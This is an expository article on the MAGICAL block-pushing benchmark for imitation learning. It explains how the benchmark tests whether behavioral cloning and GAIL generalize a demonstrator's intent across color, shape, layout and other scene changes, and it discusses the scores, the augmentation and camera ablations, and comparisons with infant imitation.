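# The MAGICAL benchmark: does imitation learning generalize a demonstrator's intent?

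## Imitation learning and how the benchmark tests for intent

MAGICAL is a set of simulated block-pushing tasks for testing imitation learning, which means training an agent (a robot, or a program that acts) from recorded demonstrations instead of a written objective. Toyer, Shah and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020). In one of their examples, a robot is recorded pushing a red square across a floor. An algorithm that learns from this recording should also be able to push a yellow circle across the floor, and to push the block from a different starting position. The benchmark measures how well algorithms handle such changes.

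Engineers turn to imitation learning when they can show a task more easily than they can specify it. The usual alternative is a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions and so defines what the agent should achieve, and for many everyday tasks a good one is hard to write. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, set out the general scheme. A demonstrator produces trajectories, which are ordered lists that pair each state of the environment with the action the demonstrator took there. The algorithm then fits a policy to these lists. A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In the simplest case, fitting means choosing the policy's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

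Σ (over all recorded states s) ℓ(demonstrator's action in s, policy's action in s)

Here ℓ measures how far apart two actions are. The sum runs only over states in the recordings. If the block was red in every recording, no term constrains what the policy does when the block is yellow.

The recording also leaves the goal open. The red square's movement fits the rule "push the red block across", but it also fits "push whatever block is there", "put a block in that spot", and "drive forward for six seconds with the gripper closed". These rules all produce the same behavior in the recorded scene, but their results can differ once the block changes color or position. Intent is the goal the demonstrator was pursuing, as opposed to the particular motions and objects in the recording. Toyer and colleagues use the term robust imitation learning for the problem of learning from a few demonstrations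 in one environment and then achieving the same goal in different ones.

The MAGICAL paper's motivating example is a household robot whose owner steers it by remote control through doing laundry, watering plants and feeding a pet salamander. The robot would be of little use if it needed thirty demonstrations to learn that the food goes inside the tank and not next to it. Toyer (2024), in the dissertation *Robust Task Specification for Learning Systems*, adds that human time is expensive and skilled demonstrations can be hard to get, so an algorithm must learn from few of them. Toyer describes the ability this requires as combinatorial generalization, which means taking apart the techniques in a demonstration and recombining them to solve the same task in a new setting.

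Standard imitation learning has a narrower goal than generalizing a demonstrator's intent. One reviewer of *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) wrote that ordinary methods assume the environment works the same way in training and in testing, so of course they fail when a test breaks that assumption. The review was published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, and Toyer and colleagues credit their reviewers with helping them clarify the distinction. An algorithm can score low on the benchmark and still do the job it was designed for, because that job falls short of what the owner of a household robot would need.

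### Why earlier tests could not tell copying from understanding

Before 2020, researchers mostly tested imitation learners on tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), for example, used nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. The paper introduced GAIL, which trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. For each task, Ho and Ermon trained an expert policy with the true objective, sampled demonstrations from it, and trained the imitators on those samples. They then scored every imitator on the same task, with the expert's performance set to 1 and a random policy's set to 0. On the simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached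 at least 70 percent of the expert's performance.

A result like this shows that the imitator can do what the expert did under nearly the same conditions. An agent could get a high score either by grasping the goal or by memorizing the right movements, because the starting conditions barely changed between attempts. Gavenski and colleagues describe a pole-balancing task in which the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed each start at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. They also point out that in many such environments, the agent can use its first few moves to reach a state it has seen in the demonstrations, and from there it only has to match the recorded states.

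Another problem was that in most of the popular tasks built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the goal is to run forward, which leaves an algorithm almost nothing to infer. Shah later made the same complaint about Atari games in the *Alignment Newsletter*. In Pong, a player either hits the ball back or loses the point, so there are few goals a demonstrator could plausibly have had. Shah added that the built-in scores can also be misleading, since a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, can collect 1,000 points by standing still.

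These habits continued after the benchmark was published. Gavenski and colleagues counted 66 test environments in the literature they surveyed and found that six accounted for more than 80 percent of all uses. Five of the six are among the simple environments where, they warn, an agent can copy its teacher without understanding the task.

A few researchers had already run harder tests. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forward, then disabled and shrank its two front legs for the test, so that the old gait no longer worked. On the intact ant, GAIL's policy scored 1,358.7 against the expert's 1,537.9. On the disabled ant, the same policy scored −58.8 and did not move forward. They ran a similar test in a small maze, moving the wall between training and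 testing. The copied policy kept to a path that was now blocked. They wrote that the field's usual evaluation can in a sense count as "testing on the training set".

Qureshi, Boots and Yip adopted both ideas, the ant without its front legs and the rearranged maze, in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each of these one-off adaptations changed a single thing, which makes it hard to tell what else a policy had or had not learned, and the ant's goal was still to run forward. Toyer and colleagues also considered the existing benchmarks for generalization in reinforcement learning, some of which vary their scenes considerably. In those benchmarks, a reward specifies the goal during training, so the agent has to reach a known goal under new conditions but never has to infer the goal from someone else's behavior.

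### The workspace and the definition of a task

All MAGICAL tasks take place in the same two-dimensional square workspace, seen from above. It contains a small robot with a gripper, along with blocks and goal regions. The robot can push or grip the blocks, which are squares, pentagons, stars or circles colored red, green, blue or yellow. Goal regions are colored rectangles on the floor that the robot can drive over but cannot move.

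The robot has 18 possible actions, one for each combination of two gripper commands (squeeze or let go), three forward-and-back commands and three steering commands. Toyer and colleagues kept the list short so that people could record demonstrations on an ordinary keyboard. They recorded 25 demonstrations for each task themselves and deliberately varied their strategies, for instance by building the same clusters of blocks in different places. The software is public, so anyone can install it and drive the robot with the arrow keys and close the gripper with the space bar.

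The learner receives images, with no list of objects or coordinates. At each step it gets the current frame and the previous three, which together cover about half a second. Each frame is shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. The benchmark uses images because their format stays the same however many blocks the scene contains, and because they show the learner roughly what the human demonstrator saw. The frames can come from an egocentric camera, which moves and turns with the robot, or an allocentric camera, which is fixed on the workspace. The egocentric view is the default, although it often leaves part of the workspace out of sight.

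Formally, a task has three parts, written (S, vᴰ, V):

- S is a scoring function. It takes the full record of an attempt and returns a number from 0, the score of a robot that does nothing, to 1, the score of a perfect demonstrator.
- vᴰ is the demonstration variant, the one fixed scene in which people record all the demonstrations.
- V is the set of test variants, versions of the task that randomize some aspect of the scene and come with no demonstrations.

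The learner is never given S. It learns from recordings made in vᴰ and must then act in scenes drawn from the variants in V. Each variant specifies how starting scenes are generated, what physics are possible, and how long an attempt lasts. All variants of a task have the same attempt length, and an attempt continues for that full length even after the robot succeeds, because stopping on success would leak information about the goal.

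Toyer and colleagues note that one can view this setup as ordinary generalization from a single sample. The possible versions of a task form a population, and the learner sees several demonstrations of one version before having to perform on the others. More demonstrations of that version would teach it more about the scene but little about which features of the scene matter. The researchers therefore expected success to require another source of information about the demonstrator's goal.

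### Eight tasks and seven ways to change them

The tasks range from a five-second drive to forty seconds of sorting.

| Task | What the robot must do | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 10 s |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 5 s |
| MatchRegions | Push every block of the goal region's color, and no other, into the region | 15 s |
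| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 22.5 s |
| FindDupe | Find a duplicate of the block inside the goal region and push it in as well | 12.5 s |
| FixColour | Push out the one block whose color differs from that of its goal region | 7.5 s |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into separate clusters by color | 40 s |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into separate clusters by shape | 40 s |

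Each test variant starts from the demonstration scene and alters it in one of these ways.

| Test variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Jitter | The robot and all objects shift and turn slightly, by up to 5 percent of the possible range |
| Layout | The robot and all objects start at random positions and angles |
| Colour | Blocks and goal regions take random colors, within the limits of the task |
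| Shape | Blocks take random shapes, within the limits of the task |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks changes, together with their colors, shapes and positions |
| Dynamics | Friction and the strength of the robot's motors change slightly |
| All | Every change that applies to the task happens at once |

Toyer and colleagues list the combinations of task and test variant that do not exist in their software documentation, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (2020). MoveToRegion has no blocks, so it has no Shape or CountPlus variant. MoveToCorner has no CountPlus or Layout variant, because those changes would make its goal ambiguous. That leaves 52 combinations.

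Testing the variants separately makes it possible to diagnose why a policy fails. A policy that does well in the demonstration scene but fails under Jitter has probably memorized a sequence of movements, since the only change is a small displacement. A policy that succeeds under Jitter but fails under Layout can correct for small deviations but cannot do the task from a new starting point. The change in Dynamics is not visible in the image, so the robot can detect it only from how things move. Failures under CountPlus are harder to interpret because the variant changes the blocks' color, shape and position as well as their number, and the number may not have caused the failure.

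The Colour variant best separates intent from habit. In MoveToCorner the block's color is irrelevant, so a policy that has learned the task should behave identically whether the block is red or yellow. In MatchRegions color decides which blocks belong in the region, so the robot has to go to different blocks when the colors change. ClusterColour and ClusterShape are an even closer pair. In both, the robot sorts a jumble of blocks in four colors and four shapes into clusters, but in ClusterColour it must group them by color and ignore shape, while in ClusterShape it must do the opposite. A learner therefore cannot pass by always ignoring color or always responding to it, and has to infer from the demonstrations whether color matters. The Shape variant works the same way, since shape matters in FindDupe and ClusterShape but not in MakeLine or MatchRegions.

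### Scoring an attempt

The score depends only on where things are when time runs out, not on the route taken. Some researchers instead evaluate imitators by the distance between the agent's trajectory and the demonstrator's. Gavenski and colleagues describe how an agent that follows the demonstrated path but stops just short of the goal may then score better than one that reaches the goal by another route. A test of intent should rank the second agent higher.

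MatchRegions shows how a score comes together. Call the blocks that share the goal region's color targets and all the others distractors. The score is

S = (targets in the region ÷ all targets) × (1 − distractors in the region ÷ all blocks in the region)

Suppose the scene has three targets and two distractors, and the robot finishes with two targets and one distractor in the region. It has delivered two thirds of the targets, and one third of the objects in the region are distractors, so the score is 2/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.44. If it had left the distractor outside, it would have scored 0.67.

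The formula also rewards some behavior that has little to do with the goal. A robot that ignored color and swept all five blocks into the region would get 3/3 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.6, which is more than the robot that sorted by color and made two mistakes. A mid-range score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a policy has partly learned the rule.

Of the other tasks, MoveToRegion and FixColour give no partial credit. In MoveToCorner, the score falls steadily as the block's final position gets further from the top left corner, reaching zero at about the middle of the floor. In MakeLine, one stray block halves the score and a second brings it to zero. The two clustering tasks score zero until more than half of the blocks are in the right cluster, and then the score rises linearly, so a robot with three quarters of the blocks in place gets 0.5. FindDupe lowers the score for distractors in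 the region, and gives zero unless the original block is still there and at least one duplicate has joined it. Sweeping every block into the region would earn partial credit in FindDupe too. An average over all eight tasks therefore combines scores that do not mean quite the same thing.

### What the designers required of the tasks

One of Toyer and colleagues' three requirements for the tasks was that a person who watched a handful of demonstrations could infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants. Otherwise the test would be unfair, since no learner can recover an intent that the demonstrations leave ambiguous. If every red block in ClusterColour were also a square, for example, an observer could not tell whether the demonstrator was sorting by color or by shape. The researchers therefore chose demonstration scenes that rule out the obvious misreadings, relying on their own judgment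 about what a human observer would conclude.

The tasks also had to require shared skills, such as handling blocks, recognizing colors and shapes, and relating one object to another. An algorithm that trains on several tasks at once could in principle transfer knowledge between them. It might learn from one task that blocks come in different colors, or how a star-shaped block behaves in the gripper, and use this in another task whose demonstrations didn't include it.

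Finally, existing algorithms had to be able to solve the demonstration variant of each task, though the published results only partly meet this requirement. If a policy cannot complete the task even in the scene it trained on, its failure in a changed scene is not evidence about how well it generalizes. One NeurIPS reviewer at first thought the whole benchmark was solvable, and argued that a benchmark should instead be beyond existing algorithms. The reviewer cited Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that led researchers to develop good exploration methods because no program could play it. After the authors explained that the requirement covered only the demonstration variants and that the test variants were hard, the reviewer raised the paper's rating.

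Another reviewer said that the benchmark suits methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings, but that it is unclear how to apply it to methods that consult the demonstrator again during training. This excludes an obvious remedy for ambiguity, such as asking the demonstrator whether the color of the block matters.

The reviewer who had wanted harder tasks also doubted that an algorithm that did well in such an artificial world would be any better at feeding a salamander. This doubt is a stronger reason to discount good scores than bad ones. Real homes differ from one another in far more ways than these scenes do, so success on colored blocks would be only modest evidence that an algorithm is ready for them. But a policy that cannot push a block because its color has changed has failed at something very basic, and a messier environment seems unlikely to help.

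## What two standard imitation learners took from the demonstrations

Toyer and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on the benchmark: GAIL and behavioral cloning (BC), the simplest form of imitation learning. Both learn from the same recordings, but GAIL also practices in the simulator.

### How behavioral cloning and GAIL learn

BC treats the recordings as a heap of separate examples, each of which pairs what the robot saw with the action the demonstrator took next. A neural network takes in the images and gives each of the 18 possible actions a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make the log loss as small as possible:

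L(θ) = − average over all recorded pairs (s, a) of log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a, given s. An example adds 0.11 to the average if the network gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives that action a probability of 0.1. The training program draws 32 pairs at random, computes their loss, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this 20,000 times. Ten recordings of MoveToCorner contain at most 800 pairs, so training uses each one hundreds of times.

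BC copies whatever is in the recordings, including things the demonstrator did not intend as part of the task. In early runs, the robot would reach a point where the demonstrator had most often paused and never leave it. Toyer and colleagues solved this by deleting every moment of inaction from BC's training data.

Small mistakes are a more general problem. Ho and Ermon, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that BC tends to need a lot of data because its errors compound. One slightly wrong action puts the robot in a position that the recordings do not cover, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Learning from images adds to the difficulty. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, point out that in MAGICAL a turn of a few degrees can change the right action from "left" to "right", though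 a person would hardly notice the difference between the images. In ordinary image classification, the categories usually look obviously different, like a plane against the sky and a deer in the woods.

GAIL trains two networks against each other, a policy and a classifier. It repeats these steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and the program stores what it saw and did.
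2. The classifier trains on a mixture of these attempts and the human recordings. Its output D(s, a) should be close to 1 for the robot's behavior and close to 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. The policy receives −log D(s, a) as its reward at each step. An action that the classifier confidently attributes to the robot (D = 0.9) earns 0.11, and one that passes for the demonstrator's (D = 0.1) earns 2.30.
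4. A reinforcement learning update makes the better-rewarded actions more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move at once.

In one formula, the policy π tries to maximize, and the classifier D to minimize,

− average over the robot's behavior of log D − average over the recordings of log(1 − D) + λH(π)

The last term gives the policy a small bonus for staying random, which keeps it exploring. Toyer and colleagues let each run take a million steps in the simulator, or about 35 hours of driving.

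Because the classifier scores the states that the robot reaches, GAIL can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Ho and Ermon showed that, with an ideal classifier, the policy comes to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. But GAIL trains only in the demonstration scene, so a policy that matched the demonstrator perfectly there would fully satisfy the training objective, regardless of what it did with a block of another color. Chen and colleagues also note that the classifier does not in general become a valid reward function for the task.

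### The experiment and its overall scores

Toyer and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on each task. Each run used a random selection of 10 of the 25 recorded demonstrations, and both algorithms got the same five selections. After training, the robot made 100 attempts in each variant of its task, and the researchers averaged the scores. A BC run took about half an hour and a GAIL run about ten hours. Both algorithms used images from the egocentric camera, and some of the training images were randomly altered.

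These are the averages across tasks:

| Algorithm | Demonstration variant | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Both algorithms performed a little worse when objects moved slightly or changed shape, and much worse when objects moved to new places or changed color. GAIL did better than BC in every condition except the color change.

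A reviewer of the paper by Toyer and colleagues complained of a huge level of noise in these averages, whose standard deviations reach 0.42 for GAIL. Most of that spread comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On MatchRegions alone, GAIL's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.03 in the demonstration variant. A few single-task results are still noisy, such as GAIL's score of 0.33 on MakeLine, which has a standard deviation of 0.19.

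### One task in detail

The MatchRegions task, in which the robot must push every block of the goal region's color into that region, shows more clearly what the policies learned.

| Variant of MatchRegions | GAIL | BC |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Jitter | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Dynamics | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Colour | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Layout | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| CountPlus | 0.14 | 0.07 |
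| All | 0.14 | 0.05 |

GAIL had clearly learned more than a fixed sequence of key presses, since its policy could steer toward blocks that had shifted a little, handle blocks of unfamiliar shapes, and cope with slightly different friction and motor strength. But it had not learned that the goal region's color determines which blocks to fetch. When the colors changed and different blocks became the right ones, its score fell by two thirds, to 0.31. Even that score may not show that GAIL had partly learned the rule, since a robot that kept fetching blocks from the old positions would sometimes bring a matching one by luck. The low CountPlus score adds little evidence that GAIL missed the rule, because that variant also moves the blocks, and moving them alone cut GAIL's score to 0.21.

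The high Shape score is also weak evidence that the policy inferred the demonstrator's intent, because shape does not matter in MatchRegions. A policy that ignores shape passes as easily as one that has inferred that shape is irrelevant. In ClusterShape, where the robot has to sort by shape, GAIL's score fell from 0.44 in the demonstration scene to 0.01 under Shape. FindDupe is a partial exception, since GAIL scored 0.95 there with new shapes even though the duplicate must match in both shape and color.

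The tests with changed colors show most clearly that the learners picked up a habit tied to the demonstrations. In MoveToRegion, the robot only has to drive onto a colored rectangle, and the scene has no blocks. GAIL succeeded in every attempt in the demonstration scene, but in only 40 percent of attempts when the rectangle stayed in place and its color was randomized. BC's score dropped from 0.89 to 0.60 with the same change.

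### What the robots did when they failed

Toyer and colleagues also watched the trained robots. On FixColour, where one block sits in a region of the wrong color, the robot drove forward in much the same arc wherever it started. On MoveToCorner and FindDupe, it sometimes drove to one side of a block that had shifted slightly, as if the block were still in its old place. Robots often froze or set off in the wrong direction when an object had a new color. New shapes did not cause these problems in most tasks where shape was irrelevant.

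The researchers had not expected color to cause more trouble than shape. Changing a block's color in a simulation doesn't affect how it moves, and a person would barely notice the change. But for a network trained on one scene, the color of some pixels may be the most reliable sign of what to do next. Repeating the same arc is good evidence that a policy has memorized a movement. Freezing is harder to interpret, because the policy could have learned the wrong goal or could simply be unable to handle the unfamiliar image.

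### Tasks that neither algorithm learned

Three of the eight tasks did not meet the designers' requirement that existing algorithms could solve the demonstration variant.

| Task | BC, demonstration variant | GAIL, demonstration variant |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterColour | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| ClusterShape | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| MakeLine | 0.48 | 0.33 |

A robot would earn 0.16 on ClusterColour by putting about 58 percent of the blocks in the right cluster every time. A policy with that score has not learned to sort blocks by color even in the scene it trained on, so its score of 0.01 when the colors change doesn't show whether it understood the demonstrator. This weakens the benchmark, because the two clustering tasks were its closest test of intent. One comparison on ClusterShape is still informative, because GAIL had partly learned that task. Its score fell from 0.44 to 0.02 when only the colors changed,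 although color is irrelevant to the task.

The weakness in color and position is clearer when these three tasks are left out, so it is not a side effect of including tasks that were too hard. On the other five, GAIL averages 0.98 in the demonstration scene, 0.96 under Dynamics, 0.95 under Shape and 0.93 under Jitter, but only 0.39 under Colour and about a third under Layout. BC averages 0.83 in the demonstration scene, 0.55 under Colour and 0.19 under Layout. The Shape and Layout averages each leave out one task that lacks the variant.

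### What counts as a low score

Toyer and colleagues write that scores under Layout, CountPlus and All were close to zero on every task except MoveToCorner and MoveToRegion, but their per-task results include other exceptions. Under Layout, GAIL scored 0.32 on FixColour, 0.21 on MatchRegions and 0.20 on MakeLine. FixColour gives no partial credit, so 0.32 means that in about a third of its attempts the robot fixed the right block and disturbed no others.

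It is hard to judge whether a third is a lot, because the paper reports no score for a robot that drives around at random. Such a robot might score above 0 by knocking the right block out of its region. Ho and Ermon's scale avoided this problem by putting a random policy at 0.

Some of the other algorithms in the paper offer a rough substitute. One is WGAIL-GP, a version of GAIL with a different measure of how far the robot's behavior is from the demonstrator's. It scored 0.93 on FixColour in the demonstration scene but only 0.08 under Layout. Another, apprenticeship learning, trains the robot to match the demonstrator's average on learned image features. It failed at almost everything and scored 0.02 under Layout. GAIL's 0.32 therefore looks like more than luck, which suggests that its policy carried over something useful to new layouts, even if the robot often repeated the same arc.

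It is also unclear how close to a perfect score of 1 a person could get, because the paper reports no human scores on the test variants, although the software lets anyone drive the robot from a keyboard. A person with 40 seconds to sort an unfamiliar jumble of blocks might fall short of 1. Human scores would also have tested the designers' assumption that an observer can infer each goal from a handful of demonstrations. The missing baselines matter little for the steepest drops, such as GAIL's fall from 0.98 to 0.10 on FindDupe under Layout, but more for scores in the middle of the range.

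### Whether the algorithms were bound to fail

The reviewer who expected BC and GAIL to fail attributed this to changes in how the environment responds to actions, but the results do not fit this explanation well. The Dynamics variant makes such changes, and it lowered scores the least of any variant, taking GAIL's average on the five learned tasks from 0.98 to 0.96. That change was deliberately slight, and a stronger one might have lowered scores more. The Colour variant does not change the physics, yet it reduced GAIL's score by more than half.

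A broader form of the objection, that neither algorithm is guaranteed to work in scenes unlike the ones it trained on, is harder to dismiss. Toyer and colleagues themselves call the overall failure unsurprising. They consider the benchmark useful because it breaks the failure down by type of change. Testing the variants separately showed that new shapes did almost no harm while new colors ruined performance, a difference the general argument gives no reason to expect.

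The same reviewer asked for more algorithms, as evidence that the benchmark ranks them sensibly. Toyer and colleagues added WGAIL-GP and apprenticeship learning, and the reviewer raised the paper's rating to 6 but still found its case for how the benchmark distinguishes algorithms too brief. WGAIL-GP had a lower average than GAIL under every reported type of change, but the order of BC and GAIL depended on the variant, so the results do not give a single ranking. Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, reran BC and GAIL on three of the tasks. BC scored 0.78 on MoveToCorner to GAIL's 0.49, and the two were nearly level on MoveToRegion and MatchRegions. GAIL's overall lead in 2020 is thus weak evidence that it is the better imitator.

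### The comparison with infants

Toyer and colleagues contrast their results with human imitation. They write that even 14-month-old infants can apply what they have seen to objects of a different color and shape, or in a room that looks different. They cite an experiment from *Deferred Imitation Across Changes in Context and Object* (Barnat, Klein and Meltzoff, 1996). An adult showed each infant how to pull apart a toy dumbbell, press a recessed button with a stick to sound a buzzer, and shake a plastic egg. The adult performed each act three times in about 20 seconds, and the infants could not touch the objects. Ten minutes later, the infants had 20 seconds with each object.

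In the main comparison, twelve infants watched the adult use the objects, then received the same objects in the same room, and produced an average of 2.58 of the three acts. Another twelve watched the adult use brightly painted, half-size objects inside an orange polka-dot tent, then received plain, full-size ones in a white room, and produced an average of 1.42. Infants who had seen no demonstration averaged 0.33. Two earlier experiments with 48 other infants changed the room and the objects' size but not their color, and the infants who had seen the acts also did far better than the controls.

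The infants clearly generalized, and from three short demonstrations instead of ten, but the changes reduced their advantage over the control group by about half. The algorithms lost a similar proportion under Colour on the five tasks they had learned, where GAIL kept about 40 percent of its score and BC about two thirds. The scales differ too much to rank the infants against the algorithms, and the infants faced several changes at once, but the contrast on color is less stark than Toyer and colleagues suggest.

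They also misreport one detail, because the experiment did not change the objects' shape. Barnat and colleagues argue that infants of this age rely heavily on shape and expect objects of the same shape to work the same way, which may be why a new color did not stop the infants. The algorithms, by contrast, coped with new shapes but had trouble with new colors.

The evidence on changed surroundings is stronger. Klein and Meltzoff gave 96 one-year-olds a similar test with five objects in *Long-term memory, forgetting, and deferred imitation in 12-month-old infants* (1999). Moving from the polka-dot tent to an ordinary room made no difference to how many acts the infants copied, after either three minutes or a week. The drop in the 1996 experiment therefore probably came from the altered objects, as Barnat and colleagues suspected.

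The infants also had an easier problem in some respects. They were given one object at a time, within reach, so they never had to pick the right one out of several or plan a new route to it. Changes of that kind reduced the algorithms' performance most. The infants had more than a year of experience with objects before the test, whereas BC had only ten recordings of a single scene.

It is also unclear how much the infants understood about what the adult was trying to do. In a well-known 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds copied an odd action only when the adult seemed to have chosen it freely, and the researchers concluded that infants reason about why people act. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reject that conclusion because they changed how distracting the surroundings were and got the reverse of the pattern that such reasoning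 predicts. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found that close to half of the infants they tested later switched on a light with their forehead after seeing an adult do it, but found no evidence that the infants had worked out the adult's reasons. The infants in the 1996 experiment may likewise have remembered what to do with a familiar-looking object without inferring a goal.

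## Attempts to improve generalization: images, extra tasks, pretraining and scale

Toyer and colleagues tested three common aids to generalization: randomly altered training images, a camera that moves with the robot, and training on all eight tasks at once. BC and GAIL already had the first two in their standard setup, so the experiments took those away. These are the average scores:

| Setup | Demonstration variant | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
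|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, standard | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, unaltered images | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL, standard | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, unaltered images | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
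| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

### Altering the training images

Augmentation means randomly changing the training images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. For BC, the program shifted each image by up to 5 percent of its width and height, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, changed its colors slightly and added noise to the pixels. It did not change the action paired with the image.

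Augmentation raised BC's score from 0.37 to 0.56 under Jitter, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 under Layout. Shifting an image while keeping its recorded action trains the network to take the same action when things are slightly out of place. That action is still right for displacements of a few percent, which is what Jitter tests. But under Layout, the block may start on the other side of the robot, which requires a different action, and altering a recorded image cannot supply it.

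Almost all of the benefit came from shifting and rotating the images. With only the color changes and noise, BC scored 0.33 under Colour, the same as with no augmentation. But the program changed hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees around the color wheel, which is far too little to turn a red block yellow. Every pixel in an image got the same hue change, so a much larger change would still have left a red block matching a red goal region. Stronger recoloring might therefore have helped more.

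Shifting and rotating sometimes helped with new colors too, raising BC's Colour score on FindDupe from 0.43 to 0.60. Toyer and colleagues speculate that these changes push the network to detect edges and corners whatever their color. But on MoveToRegion, BC scored higher under Colour without any augmentation (0.75) than with it (0.60).

Augmentation mainly helped GAIL learn the task in the first place. The researchers altered only the classifier's images, because altering the policy's images made training unstable. Without augmentation, GAIL's score on the demonstration variant of MatchRegions fell from 0.94 to 0.44. A classifier trained repeatedly on the same ten recordings can probably learn to recognize them by incidental details, and its output then gives the policy little information about how to improve.

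### Changing the camera

Replacing the egocentric camera with the allocentric one, which is fixed on the workspace, traded one kind of generalization for another. GAIL's scores on MoveToRegion, where the robot drives onto a colored rectangle, show this most clearly:

| Camera | Demonstration variant | Layout | Colour | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Allocentric | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

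With the egocentric camera, the robot tended to turn in one direction until the rectangle was in the middle of its view, then drive forward. This works wherever the rectangle is, as long as the robot recognizes it. With the allocentric camera, the robot often spun in place or got stuck in a corner when the rectangle had moved.

A robot that always drives to the same spot would succeed under Colour, because the rectangle stays in the same place in that variant. The allocentric policy's score of 0.95 there is therefore weak evidence that it learned to ignore color. Its score of 0.08 under Layout suggests that it had learned roughly to drive to one spot.

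The pattern was similar on FindDupe, where switching GAIL to the allocentric camera raised its Colour score from 0.23 to 0.50 and lowered its Layout score from 0.10 to 0. Some of the harder tasks also became impossible to learn. For example, GAIL's score on the demonstration variant of ClusterShape dropped from 0.44 to 0.

### Training on all eight tasks at once

Toyer and colleagues trained one network on ten recordings of each task to see whether it could carry skills from one task to another. The tasks shared every layer of the network except the last, which was separate for each task.

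With shared training, GAIL's average score in the demonstration variants fell from 0.72 to 0.37. It still mastered MoveToRegion (1.00) and FixColour (0.99), but its average on the other six tasks dropped from 0.63 to 0.16. Because the policies had not learned those six tasks, their scores are little evidence of whether shared training helps a policy generalize. The two tasks GAIL mastered are a fairer test, and shared training showed no benefit on them. GAIL's Layout and Colour scores on both were slightly lower than with separate training, and its Jitter score on FixColour fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

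The training budget may explain part of the failure. The researchers kept the settings from the single-task runs, including the total of a million simulator steps, and split each batch of training data evenly among the tasks. Each task seems to have had about an eighth of the training it had in the single-task runs, so the experiment is weak evidence against multi-task training in general.

BC did better, with a drop from 0.64 to 0.59 in the demonstration variants. Its score on FixColour rose from 0.62 to 0.76. But its Colour score fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner and from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe, although the network had seen a wider range of colors. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the policy may have used color to tell the tasks apart. If so, the extra tasks made the policy depend on color in a new way.

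### Pretraining on random behavior

Toyer and colleagues also suggested that data from other tasks might be more useful for a different kind of training, such as learning to predict how a scene changes. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on three MAGICAL tasks. Letting a robot move at random is much cheaper than recording people, so they combined five demonstrations of each task with 150,000 steps of random behavior in the demonstration scene. Before BC began, the network trained on this data with one of five methods:

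- Dynamics: predict the next image from the current image and action.
- Inverse dynamics: identify the action that led from one image to the next.
- Variational autoencoder: compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it.
- SimCLR: give altered copies of the same image similar codes, and different images different codes.
- Temporal CPC: give similar codes to images recorded one second apart.

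BC then trained the whole network on the demonstrations as usual, with augmentation. The scores below are averages over the demonstration and test variants.

| Task | BC after pretraining (range of five methods) | BC with augmentation | BC without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchRegions | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

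Pretraining did nothing for the average on MatchRegions. On MoveToRegion, all five methods beat BC with augmentation, but so did simply turning augmentation off.

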